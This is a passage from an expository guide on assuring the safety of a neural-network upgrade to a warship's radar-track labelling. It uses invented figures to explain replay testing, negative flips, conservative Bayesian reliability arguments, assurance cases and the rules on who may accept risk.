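| Links between radar, labelling function and console | Years without corrupted data | Needs fresh evidence, because the inputs and timing differ |
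| Operator's check | Share of wrong labels caught | Needs fresh evidence, because the errors differ |
| Ship as a whole | Wrong engagements per year | Needs a new argument, because it depends on the labels and the operators |

The radar's service record is still mostly valid after the upgrade, but it covers only what the crew counted as a fault at the time. If the radar sometimes lost a track for a second, the old rules might have worked anyway, and nobody would have noticed the gap. The network needs a longer stretch of data from each track, so the same gap could lead to a wrong label.

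The records of safeguards that the upgrade leaves unchanged need similar care. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that engineers cannot estimate how effective a safety monitor is without considering the vehicle it protects. If an interlock on the ship stopped 60% of the old rules' errors, that figure depends on both the interlock and the rules. The interlock could work as designed after the upgrade and still stop a much smaller share of the network's errors.

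### The "no worse than before" claim

Regulators in several industries accept arguments that compare a new system with an old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give two examples. A US manufacturer can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be "at least equivalent" in safety to what existed before.

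The ship's testers can check such a claim by calculating how likely the network's test result would be if it were no better than the old rules. The old rules labelled 0.3% of neutral tracks hostile. A network with the same error rate would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.997^3,000) of labelling 3,000 new neutral tracks without error. The next table repeats the calculation for each group of aircraft.

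| Neutral tracks (invented) | Old error rate | New tracks, all labelled correctly | Chance of this result if the network is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft and helicopters | 1.00% | 300 | About 1 in 20 |
| All others | 0.22% | 2,700 | About 1 in 400 |
| Total | 0.30% | 3,000 | About 1 in 8,000 |

The evidence of improvement is strong on average, but marginal for light aircraft and helicopters, the group that the old rules handled worst.

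Even that marginal result was calculated as if the old error rate were exactly 1%, but that rate is an estimate from 20 errors on 2,000 tracks. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as about 0.66%. If it were, the old network would get all 300 tracks right about 14% of the time, so the test would be weak evidence that the new network is better.

The two error rates also have to come from the same traffic and the same setting. If the new test had contained no light aircraft or helicopters, the old rules' error rate on it would have been 0.22% instead of 0.3%, and a network exactly as good as the rules would have appeared to cut errors by a quarter. Kroll and Berzins argue that a learned system necessarily performs worse in real scenarios than in the laboratory, because any data set is a limited picture of the world, so comparing the old rules' errors at sea with the network's errors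 on a test bench would favour the network.

Sometimes nobody has measured the old error rate. The ship's log might list every wrong engagement that an operator refused, but it would not show a missile that the old rules labelled neutral, because there would be no engagement to refuse. Unless the ship had come under attack many times, its officers would not know how often the old rules missed a missile, and the programme could not claim that the network was no worse.

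A log that doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can make assessors overconfident. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether an autonomous vehicle should intervene and can make either error. If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two. After one failure, if its type was ignored, a modest number of further successes seemed enough to restore confidence. With the type taken into account, the number needed was up to a thousand times larger, and under some assumptions no number was enough. When a log does not record types, Salako and Muhammad advise assessors to calculate confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and use the lowest result.

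A total can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen, writing about automated vehicles, warn against such transfers even where the overall risk falls. They also describe how hard it is to build a like-for-like baseline from human drivers. A baseline is easier to build for the ship, because its engineers can run the old rules on any recorded track.

A better component can make a system worse. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a new part may meet its own specification more reliably than the old part did, even though the specification misdescribes what the system needs. Reusing an unchanged part in new surroundings carries a similar risk. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which senses the rocket's motion, in the Ariane 5 rocket. They wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no harder on the platform.

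### Replay and negative flips

In a replay, engineers feed recorded data to the old and new versions and compare their answers case by case. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

Suppose the Navy replays its 20,000 recorded neutral tracks through the network, and the network mislabels only ten, eight of which the old rules labeled correctly.

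| Neutral tracks (invented) | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules right | 19,932 | 8 | 19,940 |
| Old rules wrong | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | 19,990 | 10 | 20,000 |

The network makes 50 fewer errors than the old rules, but the old rules would have avoided 80% of the errors it makes. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this share the "negative flip impact". The share matters on the ship because the operators have learned to catch the old rules' mistakes, but not the new ones.

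Replay is also a sensitive way to test for improvement. The old rules and the network disagree on 66 tracks, and the network is right on 58 of them. If both were equally likely to be right in each disagreement, the chance of the network being right on at least 58 would be less than one in a billion. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison for AI agents that repeatedly update themselves. It estimates an improvement's size by multiplying the share of cases that changed by the new version's margin among them. For the ship, that is 66/20,000 × (58 − 8)/66, or 0.25 percentage points. The paper replaces both shares with cautious lower limits, and notes that a test may show that an improvement exists without showing how large it is.

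The same comparison can help with the weak group, light aircraft and helicopters. If that group had six of the eight negative flips, and the network corrected 19 of the old rules' 20 errors in it, the chance of doing so well by luck, without being any better than the old rules, would be about 0.7%. With the 300 new tracks, that chance was about 5%. Replay gives stronger evidence here because it uses 2,000 tracks from the group and counts the old rules' errors on the same tracks.

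*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of negative flips, the images that an old network classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. It compared two photograph classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their answers differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences were negative flips, swapping one network for the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of images with no change in accuracy. Even when a much better network replaced an early one, about 3% of images were negative flips.

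Training can reduce the number of negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with an extra penalty on images the old one had classified correctly. In one experiment, negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. This method uses the old network's numerical outputs, but the ship's hand-written rules produce only a label. A simpler method would work with rules. It gives more weight in training to the cases the old version got right. But it cut negative flips only to 5.72% in that experiment, and on a second set of photographs it raised them from 7.77% to 11.07%.

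Eight negative flips are few enough for the ship's engineers to study one at a time. A flip on an airliner flying a published route would worry them more than one on an unidentified drone. They should not expect the network's score to identify the flips, because *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips can affect cases far from borderline. It also reports that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new classes. If the contractor added a "drone" label during the upgrade, the Navy would need to replay the aircraft and missile tracks as well as the drone tracks.

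An updated model can also classify a case correctly but lose the old model's resistance to manipulation on that case. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss as a separate kind of regression. The ship's engineers could look for it by replaying each track several times with small changes to its height and speed.

All of this depends on recordings that the contractor did not use for training. Otherwise, the replay might show few or no negative flips. The comparison can also unfairly favor the old rules. If their programmers chose the speed and height thresholds by looking at these tracks, the rules would do better on them than on new traffic.

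Reusing a test set makes a pass weaker evidence, even if the contractor never sees the tracks. Suppose the contractor submits 20 versions of the network, none better than the old rules, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will pass. The Navy could make each test stricter, or reserve some patrols for testing the final version.

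Replay is also limited because the recorded aircraft cannot react to the network. Suppose the old rules labelled a helicopter hostile, the crew warned it by radio and it turned away. In the replay, the network processes data that includes the turn and labels the helicopter neutral. It appears to have corrected an error, but the helicopter turned only because the old system's hostile label led the crew to warn it. Engineers should therefore score the network on the data available before the crew acted. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with vehicles, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the estimate depends on their model of the other road users.

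### Combining the old record with new tests

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine an old system's record with tests of its replacement. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a prior that detailed. In the conservative version, they state only the beliefs they can defend and report the most pessimistic result that any prior compatible with those beliefs would give.

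Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts do not overlap, which leaves an 89% chance that both beliefs are true. Also in the worst case, the new system fails once in 1,000 demands if both beliefs are true and on every demand if either is false. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is therefore 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.111.

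A single success rules out a system that always fails. After 1,000 successes, the worst remaining case is an 11% prior chance that the new system fails about once in 500 demands. Such a system would pass all 1,000 tests about 14% of the time, compared with 37% for one that fails once in 1,000. The 1,000 successes therefore lower the 11% chance to about 4%.

| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case probability of failure on the next demand |
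|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

The result never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has not said how likely the old system is to be better than 0.001, so the worst case assumes that it is no better and that the new system only equals it. After 1,000 tests, the assessor's exact confidence in the improvement hardly matters, since the result is 0.00104 with 90% confidence and 0.001 with complete certainty.

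This lower limit makes the method a poor fit for the ship's labelling errors. From 60 errors on 20,000 tracks, an assessor might be 99% sure that the old rules' error rate is below 0.4%. If the assessor is also 90% confident that the network is no worse than the old rules, the worst-case rate after 3,000 tracks labelled without error would still be about 0.4%. The zero-failure rule gives a limit of 0.1% from the same 3,000 tracks without using the old record. The old record is most useful when the old system was much more reliable than any affordable test of the new one could show.

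Assessors can get below the limit if they can justify some probability that the old system has no faults. In the same example, setting that probability at 50% lowers the worst-case probability after 10,000 clean tests from 0.001 to 0.000037. Such a judgement may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) develops this argument further. The ship's assessors could not use this argument because the old rules had 60 known errors.

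Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's record as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After the new system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, this method gives a failure probability of about 83 in a million, while the worst case is 138 in a million. The method allows for the new system being very bad, a possibility that failure-free tests soon rule out. But if the old system was very bad, the upgrade may have made it mediocre, and a mediocre system is more likely to pass the tests.

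More good service from the old system can reduce confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which confidence rises until the old version has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls. If an assessor is 90% sure that the new version is an improvement, then in the worst case much of the remaining 10% is the possibility that the old version was excellent and its replacement is poor. Evidence that the old version was excellent makes this combination more likely.

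The effect disappears if the assessor can justify "unconditional improvement", which means being equally confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one proves to be. Adding an independent safety monitor can justify this, because the new system then fails only in cases where the old one would have failed too. If an assessor can justify unconditional improvement with 95% confidence, a long enough clean record for the old version could make them almost 95% confident, before any testing, that the new version meets its safety target. A regulator who required slightly less confidence than that could in theory skip the tests, but the decision would then depend almost entirely on the assessor's 95% confidence that the new version is no worse.

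The ship's programme cannot use this argument for a network that replaces the old rules, because the network made eight errors that the rules did not. The argument would work for neutral aircraft if the ship kept the rules as an interlock and proposed an engagement only when the rules and the network both labelled a track hostile. The pair would then label a neutral aircraft hostile only if the rules alone also did, and in the replay the pair makes this error on only two tracks. But the pair would miss at least as many missiles as the rules alone.

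A strong prior can greatly reduce the failure-free operation needed to support a safety claim. According to Bishop and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average US driver. If an assessor were already 90% confident that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles would be enough.

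Someone has to justify the 90%. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems worse, and they call choosing whichever prior gives the best result "an unethical and dangerous practice". Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had put a number on the belief that a new system was no worse, and they chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily. They suggest 50% as a cautious figure for a programmer's bug fix, reasoning that fixes help more often than they harm. A programme replacing rules with a network for the first time has no record of similar changes to consult.

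The word "conservative" can also mislead a review board. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. If the beliefs are wrong, the real worst case may be worse than the calculated one. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a reminder that even a costly assessment before operation can be badly wrong. The ship's board could ask for the result with 50%, 90% and 99% confidence in the improvement, and with different limits for the old error rate. If the decision depends on which of these values is used, the programme needs more tests.

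### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new function receives live data and records its answers, but has no authority. On the invented ship, the old rules would continue to label tracks for the operators, while the network labelled the same tracks without showing its labels to them. This tests the network on current traffic and the ship's real equipment, so it can reveal faults that a replay might miss, such as a height sent in the wrong units or a label that arrives late.

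Operators should not see the network's labels during the trial, because the labels might change how they act. The network also needs its own computer, or proof that it cannot slow the old rules down. Otherwise the trial could delay a real warning, even though the network is meant to have no authority.

A useful log covers every decision, including those where nothing happened. Salako and Muhammad describe a US trial of vehicle warning systems that recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later sorted the events into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert. The ship's log would need to record the version of the network, its inputs, both labels, the state of the friend-or-foe equipment and anything the crew did that might have changed the aircraft's behaviour.

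Reviewers then have to establish what each aircraft was. To save time, they can examine the tracks on which the old rules and the network disagreed, but they should add a random sample of those on which both agreed. In the replay, checking only the disagreements would have found eight of the network's ten errors and missed the two that the old rules also made. As in other tests, reviewers should not use the old rules' labels as the correct answers.

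The trial also takes time. A ship that records 100 new neutral tracks a day would collect 3,000 in 30 days, but if a tenth of them are light aircraft or helicopters, it would need about 300 days to collect 3,000 from that weaker group. Ten ships could do this in a month if they sailed in different waters, because ships that watched the same scheduled flights would mostly collect repeats.

The trial has to restart, at least in part, when the contractor retrains the network or the ship moves to different traffic. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the same point about vehicle fleets, where each update can make past miles less predictive.

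Shadow running cannot show how operators will respond to the network's labels, so the programme still needs the simulator trial. A peacetime patrol may also pass without a missile launch, in which case even thousands of recorded neutral tracks would not show how often the network would miss an attack.

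## Making the case and deciding whether to release

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. By this stage, the programme for the invented ship has a hazard analysis, data reports, test results and a replay of old recordings. The official who decides on release needs to know what conclusion this evidence supports and which weakness could overturn it.

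When the claim concerns safety, engineers often call the argument a safety case. Britain was the first country to formally introduce safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and industries from healthcare to high-rise building have since adopted them. Developers start the case early and keep it up to date until the system leaves service. Kroll and Berzins found in 2022 that assurance cases for AI were still "ad hoc", so a review board could not expect cases from two contractors to follow the same pattern.

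### A one-page case for the invented ship

The top claim for the invented upgrade is that the ship will endanger neutral aircraft and its own crew no more than it did with the old rules. The claim applies only under these conditions of use: the ship runs one fixed version of the network, it meets traffic like that on the test patrols, its friend-or-foe equipment works, and the operator has at least 20 seconds to check each hostile label. The top claim depends on four sub-claims, all of which must be true.

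| Sub-claim | Evidence (invented) | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network labels fewer than 0.1% of neutral tracks hostile | No errors on 3,000 new neutral tracks | Only 300 were light aircraft or helicopters, so the limit for that group is about 1% |
| Operators reject at least 70% of wrong hostile labels | They rejected 41 of 50 planted errors in a simulator | The network's real errors may be harder to spot |
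| The ship misses no more missiles than before (weakest link) | The network recognised all 40 recorded missiles, and the alarm for fast closing tracks is unchanged | The true miss rate could be as high as 7%, and nobody knows the old rate |
| The crew returns to the old rules when a condition of use fails | The crew did so in all 12 drills | The crew knew that a drill was coming |

The claims about labels and operators depend on each other, because 70% is the break-even catch rate for a network that mislabels 0.1% of neutral tracks. The simulator result only just supports the 70% figure at 95% confidence, and would not have done so if operators had rejected 40 errors instead of 41.

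The missile claim is the weakest because it rests on only 40 tracks. If the old rules also recognised all 40, the comparison would not indicate which version is better. The alarm offers some protection against fast missiles but none against a slow drone. Another 3,000 airliner tracks would not strengthen the missile claim, so the programme should spend its next test money on missile targets.

### The Pentagon's 2025 framework

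Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose basing the whole approval process on such a case. Most of them work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the others work for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, or a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The top claim for every system is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes without "introducing unacceptable risks". Each programme then writes its own sub-claims.

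The process has three phases:

1. Prepare for assurance. The programme describes the mission, the system, its AI components and any foreseeable misuse. It then defines its claims, the evidence each one needs, and how reviewers will accept or reject the case.
2. Establish assurance. Developers assess the system, fix what they find and check that each fix worked. They repeat this until the reviewers accept the case.
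3. Maintain assurance. After release, the programme monitors the system and reassesses it when something important changes.

On the invented ship, the team would commit to the 70% catch rate during the preparation phase. A dated plan would stop anyone from lowering the figure after a disappointing trial.

The framework takes its definition of risk from MIL-STD-882E but widens "harm" to include damage to society and to the mission, so a justified engagement that an operator wrongly refused would count as harm. Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is free of risk, so they ask whether the known remaining risks, and the risk of having misunderstood them, are tolerable given the mission and the department's policies. They don't set an acceptable level of risk, prescribe a method of assessment or assign roles.

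The framework is appealing mainly because it brings separate reviews together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts while a security team tests its software for familiar weaknesses. Neither notices that a misleading image placed in front of the robot could make it move dangerously. With a single argument, reviewers could see that nobody had covered this hazard. They could also reuse evidence instead of ordering similar tests for different offices, which is how the framework is supposed to speed up fielding.

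One weakness is that a persuasive but mistaken case could meet the definition of "assured", which requires only that the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial on a real programme, so the promised gain in speed is still a prediction. They also leave templates and examples to future work and acknowledge that practical use requires more detail.

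### Judging the argument

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building a case and judging how much confidence it deserves. Its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, look separately at the positive argument, the objections to it and the doubts that remain. The original manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence to the number and severity of the doubts that engineers have dealt with. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the claim that a general-purpose AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. The details of its example are made up and it does not involve a weapon, but a weapons board could apply the same checks.

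Reviewers first check that the case is logically sound, meaning that each conclusion follows from the claims below it and credible evidence supports the lowest claims. The case must state hidden assumptions as "side-claims". In Barrett and colleagues' example, a company needs one day to detect a new kind of attack, five to revise its safety case and one to take the model offline. The total is seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends, so that condition becomes a side-claim. The invented ship's case also needs a side-claim, because a 70% catch rate in the simulator is enough only if operators catch the network's real errors as often as the planted ones.

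Reviewers then weigh the evidence by asking how far it should change their minds. If *P*(*C*) is their belief in a claim before seeing the evidence, and *P*(*C*|*E*) is their belief afterwards, one simple measure is the difference:

weight = *P*(*C*|*E*) − *P*(*C*)

A board learns more from a test that raises its confidence from 50% to 95% than from one that raises it from 90% to 95%.

The same reasoning explains why varied tests tell reviewers more than repeated ones. Suppose the invented ship's reviewers are 80% sure that the network meets its target for helicopters. In a second test on the same routes, a network that meets the target would pass 95% of the time, but one that doesn't would pass 90% of the time, because it might have learned those routes. A pass would therefore raise the reviewers' confidence only to 81%. Off an unfamiliar coast, a network that misses the target might pass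 only 30% of the time. If one that meets it would still pass 95% of the time, a pass there would raise their confidence to 93%.

Reviewers also search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt part of the case. Barrett and colleagues describe three types:

| Type | What it challenges | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | In an exercise, the network labelled several friendly helicopters hostile |
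| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | Testers took some aircraft identities from the old rules |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test tracks are accurate, but none involved jamming |

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the affected claim and every claim above it unsupported. The team can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or record a residual doubt for someone to assess and accept. On the invented ship, the team cannot refute the doubt about missiles with only 40 tracks, so the top claim remains unsupported unless the team finds more evidence or an official openly accepts the doubt.

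Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own work. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team attack its own case first, then ask colleagues who did not build it, then bring in outsiders. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile-defence system. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. That comparison assumes well-matched opponents, and an outsider who gets two weeks and the contractor's summary is unlikely to balance a team that has worked on the upgrade for three years.

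Some analysts record progress by counting resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the team has resolved nine out of ten. The count doesn't reflect how serious each defeater is, so the invented programme could score 9|10 with the missile problem unresolved.

### Putting a number on confidence

A claim can include a probability without making clear how confident anyone should be in it. The hypothetical ship's 3,000 error-free tracks support an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, or below 0.15% at 99%. Choosing 99% makes another part of the case harder to support, even though it sounds safer. With a limit of 0.15%, operators would have to catch at least 80% of wrong labels to match the old system, and the simulator trial does not support that figure.

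Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine confidence in several claims. Suppose the board is 95% sure of each of the ship's four sub-claims, and that the top claim is true whenever all four are. These percentages are the board's degrees of belief, not the tests' confidence levels. If the claims are independent, the board multiplies:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

The other method adds up the doubts. Each claim leaves a doubt of 5%, so four leave at most 20%:

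1 − (4 × 0.05) = 0.80

The board can therefore be about 81% sure of the top claim if the sub-claims are independent, and at least 80% sure however they are related. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the second method, but the 80% minimum holds without it. Confidence would be exactly 80% if no two sub-claims could be false together, and 95% if all four could only be false together.

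Side-claims lower confidence in the top claim further. If the board is also 95% sure that operators catch real errors as often as planted ones, its confidence falls to 77%, and could be as low as 75%. To be 95% sure of the top claim from the four sub-claims alone, the board would have to be almost 99% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment of their case with only seven parts needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. They doubted that anyone could achieve this for claims about uncertain future events.

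Many safety specialists consider such figures falsely precise. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that advocates of numerical methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases. Some methods gave implausible results. Of 19 practitioners interviewed for another study, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that a single number could represent evidence that is largely a matter of judgement.

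The arithmetic can also give a lower result when a team argues more carefully. Suppose the invented ship's team splits the claim about returning to the old rules into one claim for broken equipment and one for unfamiliar traffic. If the board is 95% sure of each, the independent result drops from 81% to 77%, even though the argument is clearer. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust for this by hand, but that adds another subjective choice.

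To make the starting figures more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and averaged ten runs. This helps, but it doesn't show that the figures are right, since the models could make the same mistake in every run.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they assign numbers only to cases that have already passed the check for soundness, and that their calculations err on the low side. They agree that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help. This concedes much of the objection, but those uses are still worthwhile. Suppose the invented ship's board is only 60% sure of the missile claim and 95% sure of each of the other three. Treating the claims as independent gives 51%, which depends too much on opinion to decide a release. But the calculation also shows that work on the other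 three claims alone could not raise the total above 60%.

### Readiness levels

Programmes often rate a technology's maturity by technology readiness level, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The invented network might reach level 7 after one patrol in which no helicopter appeared. The radar and missiles around it would already be at level 9, which could make the upgrade look more mature than it is.

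Browne and Bailey would add five criteria, each with a minimum standard:

- Alignment: the system stays within commanders' intentions, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: tests support its reliability, including under stress.
- Governance: someone is accountable for it and controls changes to it.
- Data readiness: its training and test data suit the mission.
- Human readiness: its users have the training and procedures they need.

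The last two criteria are an improvement for upgrades, because crews and recordings inherited from the old system may not suit the new one. But Browne and Bailey do not set measurable thresholds. They would allow an urgently needed system to go ahead with one criterion partly met if the programme recorded the shortfall, yet they also say some low scores should stop a release. They suggest trying the criteria on pilot programmes but report no results from any. For now, the criteria are more useful for finding gaps in an assurance case than for grading a system.

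Browne and Bailey also want an independent team to do the assessment. The Department of Defense already requires people outside a major programme's chain of command to carry out an independent technical risk assessment before key decisions. An upgrade may be too small to need one, but its programme manager can still ask for one.

### Who may accept the risk

Under US rules, the programme manager accepts low and medium risks. Programme executive officers accept serious risks and the service's acquisition chief accepts high ones, both with the users' formal agreement. The defence acquisition executive, who oversees buying for the whole department, can also accept high risks. In a joint programme, the officials who accept risks come from the service in charge.

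Risks must be accepted before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. This can mean before a sea trial as well as before full release. The programme manager reports accepted risks at technical reviews, and any decision to field the weapon must address every serious and high risk.

In September 2026, the Department of War (DoW), as the Pentagon now calls itself, still listed the November 2020 version of these rules as current. The Navy has begun replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, so a Navy programme should get written confirmation of who can accept a serious risk.

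The hypothetical upgrade would need the acquisition chief's signature even if every sub-claim in its case were true, because its risk would still be high. At a wrong-engagement rate of 0.03%, a catastrophic mishap is almost certain over 20,000 tracks. The old system's risk was also high, so proving the upgrade "no worse than before" would not have proved it safe.

An acceptance covers the risk as officials understood it at the time. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*, if mishaps or user feedback after fielding show that a risk is higher or lower than previously thought, the revised risk needs a new acceptance.

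### Choosing between release and refusal

The accepting official does not have to choose between full release and cancellation.

| Decision | When it is reasonable | Invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Evidence supports every sub-claim in all the conditions of use | Not yet, because of the missile claim |
| Release with limits | Evidence is strong in some conditions, and the crew can tell when they end | Would reduce errors on helicopters if the ship avoided coasts, but would not help with missiles |
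| Trial use | The main gap is experience in service, and the old system can stay in control | The network labels live tracks while operators see only the old rules' labels |
| Return for evidence | A particular test could settle the main doubt | Test the network on more missile targets |
| Refuse | The upgrade is worse, or nobody can resolve the doubt at a reasonable cost | If operators caught too few wrong labels and better displays did not help |

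The best choice for the invented ship is to send the case back for more evidence about missiles and start a trial at sea in the meantime. The trial would add helicopter tracks but might never record a missile. To lower the upper limit on the missile miss rate from 7% to 1%, the network would have to recognise 299 independent missile tracks without a miss. If the Navy cannot obtain that many, the acquisition chief would have to decide whether a higher limit is tolerable.

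The Army's release process already separates trial use from operational use, but Mutuel warns that its current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. What the AI function can affect matters more than whether its use is called a trial. If operators on a "trial" ship acted on the network's labels, neutral aircraft would face nearly the same danger as after full release.

Refusing or delaying release also carries risk, because the old system wrongly engages about six neutral aircraft in every 20,000. The case should therefore state the risk of waiting alongside the risk of release.

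### A model statement for the accepting official

A short statement at the front of the case can separate what the tests established from what the programme has taken for granted. For the invented ship, it might read:

> The network labelled none of 3,000 new neutral tracks hostile. At 95% confidence, its error rate on similar traffic is below 0.1% overall and below about 1% for light aircraft and helicopters. When friend-or-foe equipment was broken, it labelled 1.5% of neutral tracks hostile. Operators rejected 41 of 50 planted errors. We assume that the next patrol's traffic will resemble the test traffic, that operators will catch real errors as often as planted ones, and that the crew will notice broken friend-or-foe equipment and return to the old rules. We do not know how often the network or the old rules would miss a real missile. The network recognised all 40 recorded missiles, but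 its true miss rate could be as high as 7%. We have not tested it under jamming, against an enemy who has studied it, or on aircraft types missing from our recordings. We ask you to approve a trial in which the old rules keep control, and to fund more missile tests. We do not recommend full release.

### Signs that the decision came first

Barrett and colleagues warn that people who write a safety case for their own system may set out to demonstrate its safety instead of finding out whether it is safe. Experts in a survey they cite feared that, without thorough outside evaluation, a safety case could become a "box-checking exercise". On the invented ship, a reviewer should be suspicious if:

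- the team chose the 70% pass mark after seeing the simulator results;
- the conditions of use exclude helicopters, and the case omits the failed helicopter test that led to the exclusion;
- "error" means a wrong label in one part of the case and a wrong engagement in another;
- testers used the network's own labels to confirm what each aircraft was;
- every recorded doubt is minor, and the authors of the case resolved all of them;
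- the programme announced a release date before the tests and treats each objection as a threat to the schedule.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Narrowing the conditions of use after a failure can be sensible if the failed test stays in the case and the crew can keep to the new limits. A fixed date may reflect a real threat. A reviewer can learn more by asking the team, before the final tests, which results would lead them to recommend against release. If they cannot name any, the tests are unlikely to affect their recommendation.

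## Watching the upgrade in service and approving the next one

Suppose the Navy obtains the missing missile evidence and releases the invented network to the fleet. The evidence for that decision comes from one version of the network, one mix of traffic, and crews who were new to the network, and all three will change. The ship may move to a coast with more helicopters, an enemy may learn which flight paths get a neutral label, operators will get used to the console, and the contractor will offer a retrained network.

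Kroll and Berzins call the general problem concept drift, in which a model stays as its developers left it while the world changes. Developers can prepare for regular changes, such as seasonal traffic, by giving the model the time of year as an input. Sudden changes are harder to prepare for, and in war an enemy has a reason to cause them.

A model's output can also distort the records that people later use to judge or retrain it. Kroll and Berzins give the example of software that sends police to areas with many reported crimes. The police then report more crimes there, which makes the next set of data more lopsided. On the invented ship, operators would radio aircraft labelled hostile and learn what they were, but would rarely radio the rest. The Navy could correct this by having crews also identify a random selection of the other aircraft.

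### What to record and who reviews it

Each assumption in the release decision needs a record that could show it to be false. These are possible alarms for the invented ship.

| Assumption at release | What to record | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The network labels fewer than 0.1% of neutral tracks hostile | What each checked aircraft really was | Three errors in 500 neutral tracks |
| Traffic resembles the test patrols | Share of light aircraft and helicopters | Share doubles from 10% to 20% |
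| Friend-or-foe equipment works | Self-tests, and replies from aircraft known to be friendly | Any failure |
| Operators have 20 seconds to check a hostile label | Time from label to decision | Any engagement with less time |
| Operators reject at least 70% of wrong labels | Results of repeated simulator trials | Catch rate below 70% |
| The ship runs the approved version | Version number and file fingerprint at each start | Any mismatch |

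If the crew finds broken equipment or a wrong version, it has to return to the old rules at once. A shore team that does not work for the contractor can review slower trends each month. The team should report any failed assumption to the official who accepted the risk, who may have to decide again whether to accept it. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, supports the record-keeping this involves by requiring data sources that relevant personnel can audit.

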